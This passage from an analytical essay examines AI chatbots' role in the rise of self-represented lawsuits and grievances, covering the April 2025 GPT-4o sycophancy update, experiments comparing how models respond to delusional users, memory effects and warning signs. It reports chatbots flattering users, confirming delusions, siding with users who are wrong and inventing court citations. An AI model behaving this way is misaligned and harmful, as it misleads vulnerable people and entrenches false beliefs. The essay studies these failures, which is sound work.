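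To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year through a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share then rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, although Kalish and others have reported the 18% as a share of self-represented filings. The archive has relatively few self-represented cases, so if those litigants use AI more than lawyers do, 18% may be too low for complaints overall.

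### Whether AI caused it

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time and they have no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they neglect other causes. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

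The debt argument fits the data poorly, because people sued over debts are defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived fell from 42% to 36%, which we would not expect if poverty were driving the rise. The enforcement argument is better, since it could explain some of the jump in 2025, though not the increase in 2024.

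Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors because they can wrongly flag people writing in a second language and had not been tested on legal text. However, only one of 800 older complaints was wrongly flagged, which weakens much of this objection because those were legal texts too. AI probably contributed to the surge, but how much remains uncertain.

Evidence from outside the federal courts is thinner. Bayles cites an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, which found 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, in federal court and some state courts. Those would include disputes like our insurance employee's, but the analysis doesn't cover complaints that stay inside a company. A National Center for State Courts study of 28 states found that self-represented cases were still below their pre-pandemic level in 2023. Contract disputes were growing fast, but they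 had already risen by 21% in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in November of that year.

Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, but sending an internal complaint to an employer or a letter to an ombudsman is free. Effort was therefore a larger part of what deterred people from complaining than from suing, so AI might increase these complaints more than it has increased lawsuits. This is only a guess based on the economics.

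### Why volume is not querulousness

None of these figures shows that more people have become querulous. To measure that, researchers would have to follow individuals over time and know what they had lost and how the pursuit was harming them. Shah and Levy counted cases, and forty thousand people who each sue once, lose, and give up would produce the same surge as a much smaller number who can't stop suing.

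The limited evidence favours the first picture. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints were more likely to be appearing for the first time. Shah and Levy checked for repeat filers by surname and found that such filers accounted for only a small part of the rise. Both checks are rough, because a person who is new to one sample may have sued many times in state court. They also miss persistence within a single case, since someone who files 60 motions in their first lawsuit would still count as a first-time filer.

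The average number of docket entries per case, which rose by 6.4 to 23.3, has a similar weakness. Every case could have gained about six entries, or one case in 20 could have gained 128 while the rest gained none. The second possibility would be much more worrying, but the published averages don't show which happened.

Settlements are more informative, because querulous people rarely settle. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. The share dismissed by a judge rose from about 60% to 63%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. As a group, the new litigants seem no less willing to settle than earlier ones. A small minority who refuse every offer could still be growing without changing these percentages, especially since their cases would tend to last longer than 180 days and so be left out.

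AI also makes a large number of filings a weaker sign of the filer's commitment. Writing eighty-seven court papers would once have taken months of work and extraordinary commitment, but with an assistant each might take a few minutes. A judge or employer who still treats a thick file as a sign of obsession will sometimes be wrong.

### How judges have responded

Patrick Schiltz, the judge in the Minnesota case, ordered the court to shred any further filings from the man without telling him. He told *The New York Times* that the general trend was "an existential threat to the federal courts". His frustration is understandable, because court staff had to read and catalogue all 50 extra papers. But the order is harsher than an English vexatious-litigant order, which still allows a sound claim. If the man ever has a good claim, he may find it hard to get anyone to look at it.

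Most sanctions so far have been for citing invented cases. Pierga lists a self-represented appellant in Missouri who had to pay $10,000 and a litigant in Michigan who was fined $2,900. A database of court cases involving AI errors held 1,353 entries when 404 Media checked it for *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Self-represented people accounted for 804 entries, and lawyers for most of the rest.

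Other judges have been more lenient. In January 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, declined to punish a self-represented man it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter". Shah and Levy's findings suggest, however, that accurate citations would not solve the problem of the volume of filings.

Courts also disagree about whether an opponent may see a litigant's chats. Bayles describes a New York federal judge's ruling that a criminal defendant's questions to Claude were not confidential because Claude was not his lawyer. Judges in Michigan and Colorado have protected self-represented litigants' chats from disclosure as part of their case preparation, and the Michigan judge called chatbots "tools, not persons". This protection makes it less likely that court records will show whether an assistant encouraged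 a lawsuit or only drafted it.

### The case for letting people use it

The Legal Services Corporation reported in 2022 that it received 1.9 million requests for help a year and turned down half of them for lack of resources. In New York City, low-income tenants facing eviction have had a right to a free lawyer since 2017, yet according to The Decoder up to half of them come to court without one. Most people who lack a lawyer have never pursued anyone obsessively, and many are defending their homes.

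Filings in Vermont's federal court are an example of what proportionate use can look like. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new filings came from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide a long-delayed application. Guides on Reddit recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. These people had a specific complaint that a court could remedy, and a decision on the application would end the matter. However, they chose Vermont because they thought its court was fast, and the influx put a strain on the court.

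Early settlements in self-represented cases also rose, from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, mostly because there were more cases. Outright wins still make up less than 1% of cases that end early. Levy told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is unclear whether people are receiving more justice in any substantive sense. That seems too pessimistic if the settlements are worth having, but the data don't include the amounts.

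Dela Torre has defended ChatGPT in a court filing as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me". Nippon Life argues that she could not have filed so much alone because of her hand injuries, but those injuries are also a good reason for her to want help with writing. Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit has written that AI holds "great promise" for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

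Specialists in legal aid are divided. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, replies in effect that chatbots should be compared with the help these people would otherwise have, which is often none, while the bank or landlord on the other side has a lawyer. That comparison seems right for someone whose claim was too small for any lawyer to take. It works less well for someone who dropped a lawyer for giving sound advice, as Nippon Life alleges happened here.

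Cohen-Sasson adds that people may value a hearing even if they lose. Most complainants probably do, and a prompt ruling might help them move on. This is less likely to be true of the people Mullen and Lester treated, who took each ruling against them as another injustice. Getting to court faster could leave them with more defeats in less time.

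## Whether the harm comes from training or from deployment

The plaintiffs in the Soelberg lawsuits blame both GPT-4o's sycophancy and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Sycophancy comes largely from how a company trains a model, while memory is part of deployment, so OpenAI could have fixed either one without changing the other. Neither may have made much difference, because someone already convinced of a plot can find support for it almost anywhere.

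Controlled comparisons could help separate these explanations. If different models receive the same conversation in the same setting, any difference in their replies comes from the models. If one model answers with and without memory, a long history or a changed system prompt, any difference comes from deployment. Testing one system with different users shows how much depends on the user. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) does this by simulating each persona with and without delusional beliefs, at the same level of distress. Giving a human adviser the same story would show whether the assistant does any worse than a person.

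Researchers have compared models, settings and users, but mostly with invented users whose delusions had nothing to do with a grievance. They have compared chatbots with human advisers only on single questions, as when Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots' answers with those of Reddit users. Nobody seems to have compared how a friend, a lawyer and a chatbot respond to the same dispute over six months.

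### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data, and that each had looked like an improvement on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

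For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, even though the scores from each reward are the same as before.

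OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it.

The episode is good evidence that training can make an assistant noticeably more sycophantic, since the product and its users stayed much the same from one week to the next. But the update also changed memory, so the episode doesn't fully isolate the effect of training. OpenAI writes that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The emergency change to the system prompt also suggests that deployment can partly make up for a fault in training, but OpenAI published no figures on how well the change worked. It also didn't report whether the update changed anyone's beliefs.

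### What users and raters reward

Claude's users also seem to reward replies that could mislead them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations graded moderate or severe for any of the three risks. This held across subjects, so it wasn't only because people rate personal chats more kindly than help with code. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values. Someone the AI has convinced of a plot has no reason to mark the conversation down, unlike someone who regrets sending an AI-written message. These ratings cover whole conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a more sceptical reply.

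A company doesn't have to train directly on such ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They built 360 artificial conversations in which a reply could easily confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers drew several of these replies at a time and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Drawing more replies hardly changed how often the chosen reply was harmful, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised harmful replies.

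If harmful and harmless replies get similar scores, the proportion of each stays about the same however hard the company trains. So this preference model probably would not have created the problem, but it would not have removed it either. The test used artificial prompts from one company and covered much more than disputes.

Public datasets of people's choices between AI replies show why a preference model might end up roughly neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three of these datasets and found that people chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. They conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that training on people's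 preferences teaches models to flatter.

The cases in which users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters are more relevant to quarrels than the overall averages. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore learn to side with people who are wrong about a quarrel and don't want to be told so, although the researchers did not test this by training a model on the votes.

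The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another AI model as the grader. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that treated the user as the authority on their own situation, which is reasonable for a question about feelings but not for a dispute with a manager. After 1,000 training steps, models graded for such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models graded for the opposite values. The researchers had picked the values most likely to increase sycophancy, and values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Still, a company could make a model slightly more sycophantic this way even if no human rater preferred sycophantic replies.

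### Different models in the same conversation

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models using the same delusional conversation. One of the researchers had written the user's messages as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and GPT-5.0 Instant had written the replies. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that he was living in a computer simulation and that the AI was conscious. Each model answered test messages from Lee after being given none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all of it, with the earlier replies presented as its own.

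Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3. The risk score covers accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee how to act on it, and misleading him about the AI. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming him, and directing him to other people for help.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change, and risky from the first message |
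| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risky and safer |

With no conversation history, GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 and GPT-5.2's was 0.33. After 50 turns, GPT-4o's had risen to 1.50 and GPT-5.2's had fallen to 0.04. The models received identical text and no system prompt, so these differences come mainly from the models themselves. We also can't put a single figure on what a long conversation contributes, because the same history raised one model's risk and lowered the other's.

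In Mehta and colleagues' chat logs, a chatbot's earlier endorsements appeared to strongly influence its later ones. In this experiment, the safer models departed from earlier replies that they had every reason to treat as their own. GPT-5.2 told Lee, "Earlier, I should have redirected much more firmly", and apologised. But it received the whole history at once. A model that had written those 116 turns itself, drifting a little further each time, might be less likely to reverse course, and GPT-5.0 had gone along with Lee to the end.

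Gemini's failures are especially relevant to grievances. It often discouraged Lee from dangerous actions, but gave reasons that assumed his delusion was true. For example, it urged him to keep taking his medication because this would help him go on cataloguing "glitches" in the simulation. An assistant might likewise persuade the insurance employee not to write to the board tonight because the email would alert her manager. That advice might stop the email, but it would also confirm her belief that he is plotting against her and give her no reason to hold back once she thought the moment was right.

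Sterna and colleagues criticise the experiment for using few models and a script that adapted as it went along. The second objection seems weak, because the script adapted only while the researcher and GPT-5.0 were producing it, and all five models were then given the same text. The use of only one history, and usually one answer per test message, is a bigger limitation. Delusions about a simulation are also easier to recognise as delusions than a suspicion about a manager.

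Later models still differ widely in how often they endorse delusions. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate was 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62% for Grok 4.20. The rate for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60%, so Google's models had improved considerably between versions. All of these models would have had similar users, which makes it hard to argue that users alone determine what a chatbot says.

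### What "26 times" compares

A widely reported figure appears to show that people who don't pay for ChatGPT get far more dangerous answers. It comes from *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026). The researchers wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis, including suspicion and grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent each message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT (the free version, the paid GPT-5 and the paid GPT-4o), always in a new chat. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated the 474 replies as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate.

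The figure of 26 in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, compares the free version's responses to psychotic messages with its responses to ordinary ones. For the paid GPT-5, the same comparison gives about 8. The headline is easy to misread as comparing free with paid ChatGPT.

The figure is also a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 5% of replies to ordinary messages were rated poor, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives 26 to 19, or a 58% chance. Poor replies would then be about 12 times as common for psychotic messages, which is still very bad. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives ratios of 43 for the free version and nine for GPT-5, and neither report explains why the numbers differ.

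GPT-5 performed better than the free version in a direct comparison. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a summary for journalists, also notes that the confidence intervals of the three versions overlapped. But the comparison can't show that price was the reason for the difference. A free user and a subscriber may get different models, and the software may give one of them more computing time for an answer. Isolating price would mean sending the same messages to the same model through both kinds of account. Free users get the worse answer whatever the cause, but the cause matters for deciding whether OpenAI should retrain a model or give free users a different one. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users pay.

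Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found a very large one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. This may be partly because OpenAI improved its models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which came out after Shen and colleagues posted their ratings in November 2025. It may also be partly because Shen and colleagues sent single messages. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two models was also much smaller without a conversation history. A test of single messages could easily miss models that get worse over months of complaints.

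### Memory and long conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied memory using real people's chats. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's whole chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

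| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

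For the first three models, a summary of the chats had a much larger effect than the chats themselves. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information in it. If so, a company could keep the memory feature and remove much of the sycophancy by rewording one instruction. GPT-5.1's results show that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

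Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and found a smaller effect on average. Placing a paragraph about the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else had little effect. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered agreement by 1.5 points, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. But long personal conversations raised agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented user.

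The same experiment allows a rough comparison of all three explanations. Without any personal context, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Across the 14 models, users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement got inappropriate agreement 34% of the time, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. Both differences are larger than the 7-point difference from adding a profile. The gap between the best and worst models will naturally look bigger than an average effect, so these figures don't measure how much each factor contributes to the harm. But they suggest that for someone with a fixed grievance, the choice of model and the person's manner could matter more than whether memory is on.

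Neither study tested a memory note that records the user's side of a dispute as fact. Such a note might have a stronger effect. The studies measured only the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether students with a more agreeable chatbot became surer that they were right.

Shimgekar and colleagues reversed the rise in their simulated users' delusional language by changing only the AI's system prompt, which supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's emergency fix. Most laboratory tests, including that of Nicholls and colleagues, use the developer interface. Klem and Peters found a gap between developer interfaces and consumer apps, so scores from these tests may not match what people see in the apps.

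### Whether companies build chatbots for engagement

Critics often say, with more confidence than the public evidence supports, that chatbots flatter people because companies want them to keep chatting. In its account of the April update, OpenAI confirms that it compares new models by users' ratings, their choices between replies, and "usage patterns". It also confirms that it launched a model its own testers had doubts about, partly because of favourable results on these measures. It doesn't say that it rewarded the model for longer conversations.

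If users like agreement, a company that keeps whichever version they like best will end up with a more agreeable product, even if it never aimed to increase engagement. Proving that engagement was the goal would require internal documents, or a comparison between products that use the same model but whose companies measure success differently.

Users also push companies to make chatbots warmer. Nicholls and colleagues recount that when OpenAI released GPT-5 with more emphasis on safety, people complained that it was cold, and later updates restored some warmth. GPT-5.2 was one of those later versions, and it still had the lowest risk score in their experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest for warmth after the full conversation with Lee. A company can apparently make a chatbot pleasant to talk to without having it confirm delusions, so commercial pressure doesn't fully excuse companies whose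 chatbots confirm them.

### Collusion at three layers

In psychiatry, collusion means accepting an unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's reports or what is known about the illness. It counts as a clinical error even if the patient is sincere. In *When AI Colludes*, a 2026 essay in *JMIR Mental Health*, the psychiatrist Tahseen argues that AI systems can make the same error, and that the clinician's job is "not to disbelieve, but to test the account".

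Tahseen defines a system as colluding when nobody has assessed whether the source is reliable, something rewards the system for agreeing, and the system has no way to corroborate what the source says. The employee's conversation about her manager could meet all three conditions even if she was honest throughout.

Tahseen looks for collusion at three layers and finds the comparison weakest at the first, the text from which a model learns to predict words. That text contains people's distorted accounts of themselves, but also textbooks and research that correct them, and the model isn't yet being trained to please anyone. The second layer is preference data, where raters choose between replies without knowing whether the account in the prompt is reliable. The third is deployment, where an unchecked account persists in memory and in the growing conversation. Tahseen thinks the comparison is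 strongest at the last two layers.

The experiments support some of this. When the researchers told Gemini that they had been testing it, it accurately described how it had reinforced Lee's delusions. So it had learned enough about mental illness from its training text to recognise this, but had not applied that knowledge. The evidence on preference data is more mixed than Tahseen suggests, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people mostly favoured agreement where it was warranted. Tahseen also cites the GPT-4o update as proof that later training can introduce sycophancy that the original model lacked. But OpenAI compared the update only with the previous release, and Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training.

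The essay has no new data, but its third condition is useful for thinking about grievances because better training can't remove it. Even a perfectly trained assistant would have only the employee's side of the story, though it could tell her that it does.

### The user's own conviction

Some people in the court cases, including the Minnesota man and, by Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre, seem to have been determined before they turned to a chatbot. The boyfriend in the Doe case seems to have kept pressing ChatGPT until it agreed with him. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, users who didn't want disagreement got more agreement, so a convinced person may partly cause the agreement that strengthens his conviction.

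*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a related view, in which psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing vulnerability. A chatbot could add to the stress by keeping someone awake or away from other people, even if it never agrees with them. A complainant who argues with a sceptical assistant late into the night might therefore still get worse. The evidence is slight, since six of the seven articles on psychosis in the review were conceptual.

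The claim that prior conviction causes *most* of the harm is harder to defend. Lee's conviction was the same in every test, yet some models reinforced it and others challenged it. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, and the kind they got changed how right they felt about their own quarrels. However, those people were not fixated on anything. An assistant's responses may have little effect on the belief of someone who has spent four years suing a bank, but we have no experiment that tests this.

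Each explanation seems to cover a different part of the harm. A person's history and circumstances best explain why they turn a lost promotion into a campaign and continue it after a ruling. Training best explains whether the assistant agrees when they ask if others are plotting against them. Deployment affects whether that agreement carries over to the next chat, which model a person who can't pay gets, and whether anyone at the company notices. For example, OpenAI's decision to restore the account of Doe's alleged stalker was a monitoring failure that no change to the model would have prevented.

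The volume of legal filings doesn't fit neatly under any of the three. It depends on a model that writes well, a low price and a person who wants to file. An assistant that never flattered anyone could still have drafted most of the 87 papers that Nippon Life attributes to ChatGPT.

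## Warning signs, and telling them from a justified complaint

An assistant could respond differently to a user whose grievance has begun to take over their life, but only if the chat contains signs of it. Complaints offices were looking for such signs long before chatbots existed. The Ombudsman of New South Wales, in Australia, published *Dealing with Difficult Complainants* in 1998. The current version, *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant* (2021), is a manual for staff who handle complaints.

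The change of title was deliberate. In the manual's first part, *What is unreasonable conduct by a complainant?*, the Ombudsman asks staff to judge what people do and to avoid calling them "difficult", "vexatious" or "querulous", because such words affect how colleagues later treat them. The Ombudsman also asks staff not to guess at anyone's mental health, since few are qualified to diagnose and those who are seldom see enough of the person. An AI assistant has at least as much reason to avoid these labels and guesses.

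The second part, *Staff strategies for responding to unreasonable conduct*, lists about 50 signs in the person's history, the outcome they want, their writing, their dealings with staff and their reaction to a refusal. According to the Ombudsman, no sign is decisive alone, but some are almost always present in cases that go wrong. Those signs could also be common in cases that end well, which would limit their use as warnings.

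Police and forensic specialists in Zurich use a shorter list, which is meant for preventing violence. Guldimann, Brunner and Habermeyer (2021), in *Bedrohungsmanagement* ("threat management"), describe eight warning behaviours:

- fixation on a person or cause
- a first act of aggression
- identification with attackers or weapons
- a burst of activity
- telling a third party about a planned attack
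- a direct threat
- a belief that violence is the last resort
- practical preparation

In *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, Guldimann and Meloy (2020) define fixation as an increasingly pathological preoccupation accompanied by a decline in the person's social life and work. Someone who thinks about a lawsuit all day but still has a job and friends would not meet that definition.

### What an assistant could see

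An assistant can't detect many of these signs, because it can't hear a user shouting at a clerk or look up a police record. The table restates the rest as things a user might type. "Data" means that Lester and colleagues found a difference between persistent and ordinary complainants in their ombudsman study. "Clinical experience" includes the experience of complaint handlers. "Inference" means that nobody seems to have tested the sign on complainants.

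| Sign in the chat | Support | Why a justified complainant might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The circle of the accused widens | Clinical experience | Officials sometimes do protect one another |
| Every refusal becomes proof of the wrong | Clinical experience | Some refusals are part of a cover-up |
| The user reopens a settled or decided matter | Clinical experience | New evidence has come out |
| The aim moves from a remedy to punishment | Data on wanting punishment; clinical experience for the shift | Some wrongdoers should lose their jobs |
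| The user keeps asking for confirmation | Inference from chat logs | An abuser has taught them to doubt themselves |
| Messages and documents multiply | Data from before AI; inference now | Nobody answered the first letter |
| The user is losing money or sleep over the dispute | Data on money; inference for sleep | The original wrong caused the loss |
| The user talks of suicide or of hurting someone | Data on threats made to staff | They are desperate, or venting |

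The oldest warning sign is a widening circle of accusation, which Casper described in 1857. Some of the data fit this pattern. Lester and colleagues found that 37% of persistent complainants, and none of the controls, took their complaint to four or more other agencies, although contacting an agency isn't the same as accusing it.

Complaint handlers and clinicians differ slightly over motives. The NSW Ombudsman treats revenge as a warning sign if it seems to be the main motive, but accepts that wanting vindication may be entirely reasonable. Mullen and Lester regard a demand for public vindication as typical of querulous people. The Ombudsman's view seems safer for an assistant. If the insurance employee wants the company to admit that it passed her over unfairly, most people in her position would want the same. It would be more worrying if she lost interest in the promotion and wanted only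 to see her manager ruined.

Threat assessors treat a burst of activity as a warning, but the evidence is mixed. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* (2022) found that, among aggrieved people who had made threats, those whose behaviour had recently escalated or who set deadlines were no more likely to approach the public figure. Approach was associated with how long the intrusive behaviour had lasted and how many means of communication the person used. The study uses approach as a stand-in for violence, and people who threaten politicians are a small and unusual group. Still, it suggests that how long a complaint has lasted may matter more than a recent burst of activity.

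Repeated requests for confirmation are one warning sign. In Claude chats that contained persecution stories, users kept asking "am I crazy?". Sharma and colleagues also used a model to grade how far users treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. Conversations that could distort the user's beliefs or choices were generally more common when each of these was more severe. The same model also graded the risk of distortion, so its overall impression of a chat may have influenced both grades.

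Several of the signs are changes over time, which a single chat may not show. When Mullen and Lester assess a patient, they trace how his claims, his grievance, the people he blames, his state of mind and his social circumstances have changed over the years. An assistant without memory would read the employee's complaint about the judge without knowing that her grievance had started with her manager.

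### How AI drafting hides the older signs

Before chatbots, a querulous letter was often easy to recognise by its style. In the ombudsman study, 57% of persistent complainants used three or more kinds of emphasis, such as capitals, underlining and coloured highlighter, compared with 11% of the controls. They asked more rhetorical questions (56% against 7%) and misused more legal terms (42% against 2%). Parts of their letters were sometimes unintelligible (42% against 2%). The style and volume of the complaints together accounted for 31% of the variation in persistence. Because the odd style was usually there from the first letter, Lester and colleagues hoped it could be an early warning.

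A chatbot can turn twelve rambling pages into a tidy letter with numbered headings. The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) describes a rise in longer, more detailed and "outwardly credible" letters to personnel departments and employment tribunals. Officials can no longer tell from such a letter whether its author could have explained the problem clearly without help.

The software also gives ordinary complaints some of the features that used to mark out querulous ones. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI-written complaints may use very formal or legal language, repeat phrases and cite laws that don't clearly apply. The New South Wales manual, written before ChatGPT, lists inappropriate legal terms, repetition and imitation of an official style as warning signs. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* adds that AI can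 exaggerate an issue and remove the writer's personal voice. If the employee's letter accuses her manager of "a sustained campaign of retaliation", ChatGPT may have chosen that phrase.

A fast reply is also a much weaker warning sign than it used to be. South Africa's advertising regulator received a detailed appeal within 20 minutes of sending out a ruling, according to Press Portal's *Advertising Regulatory Body Highlights Challenge of Hostile Complaints* (2025). The regulator did not believe that anyone could have drafted it in that time, and suspected AI. Twenty years ago, such a fast appeal might have meant that the complainant had written it in advance because she was certain she would lose, but now it may only mean that she was annoyed and used a chatbot.

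The assistant has one advantage over the official, because it has the user's own messages as well as the finished letter. The prompts may still contain the capitals, the repetition and the leaps from one enemy to the next. But people type carelessly to chatbots about everything, and nobody has published figures on how ordinary complainants write to them. Ombudsman Western Australia suggests that agencies simply ask people to say what happened in their own words. It also points out that AI helps vulnerable people to put a complaint into words at all, and that using AI doesn't matter if the agency can understand the problem.

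### When the complaint is true

The Martha Mitchell effect occurs when a clinician mistakes a true report for a delusion, often because the story sounds unlikely and the clinician can't or doesn't check it. The psychologist Brendan Maher named it after the wife of John Mitchell, attorney general under President Nixon. When she said White House officials were breaking the law, people put her claims down to mental illness. She also said she had been drugged and held under guard in California to stop her from telephoning reporters. The Watergate scandal proved her right about the White House, and in 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed her account of what happened in California.

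Stories of police surveillance, pursuit by criminals and a spouse's affair are typical examples. All are possible, but a busy doctor can seldom verify them, and an assistant usually has even less chance to check. An assistant may therefore be prone to the Martha Mitchell effect, in which a true claim is mistaken for a delusion, as well as to sycophancy. A company that trains hard against one could produce more of the other.

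Whistle-blowers show many of the signs in the table for good reasons. The Finnish salesman tried to take his story to the public after officials didn't believe it. Victims of abuse may ask again and again whether they are imagining things, because the abuser has told them they are. Jane Doe might also set off a detector, since she complained first about her former boyfriend and then about OpenAI for not acting on her report.

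Institutions can also produce these signs by handling people badly. Pal argued that the many letters and calls in the ombudsman study might be a normal reaction to bureaucracy by people who don't know the procedures and have been misled by defensive authorities. The reply to Pal was that normal reactions do not include threatening officials' families or spending everything one has on a futile claim. Pal seems right about the letters and calls, since people may keep writing only because nobody answered them, but the reply seems right about the threats, which slow answers hardly explain.

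The Ombudsman's manual has six tests for deciding whether conduct has become unreasonable. Staff consider the person's circumstances, whether the reaction is in proportion to the loss, and whether explanations calm the person down. They also consider whether they feel threatened, whether the conduct would be unacceptable in any circumstances, and any legal right the person has to the service. One man in the manual yelled at an investigation officer and turned out to have been calling an energy company 400 times a week. When the officer warned him, he calmed down, said he had trouble writing complaint letters, and accepted a referral for help with them, which a chatbot might also have given him. He would have looked like a hopeless case if the officer had considered only the number of calls.

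His response to the officer was more informative than the 400 calls, and an assistant can observe similar responses. Suppose the employee learns that the successful candidate had ten more years' experience. She might say that this could explain the decision, or that the company must have recruited that candidate as cover. The second answer is consistent with a belief that no evidence could change. But companies sometimes invent reasons after the fact, and an employee who had seen evidence of this in the manager's emails would be right to reject the explanation. Her response shows how firmly she holds the belief, but an assistant would need outside evidence to know whether it is true.

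### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector would make many mistakes, because severe cases are rare. At the rate in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, about 76,000 of every 100 million conversations would have a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 99% of the rest (its specificity).

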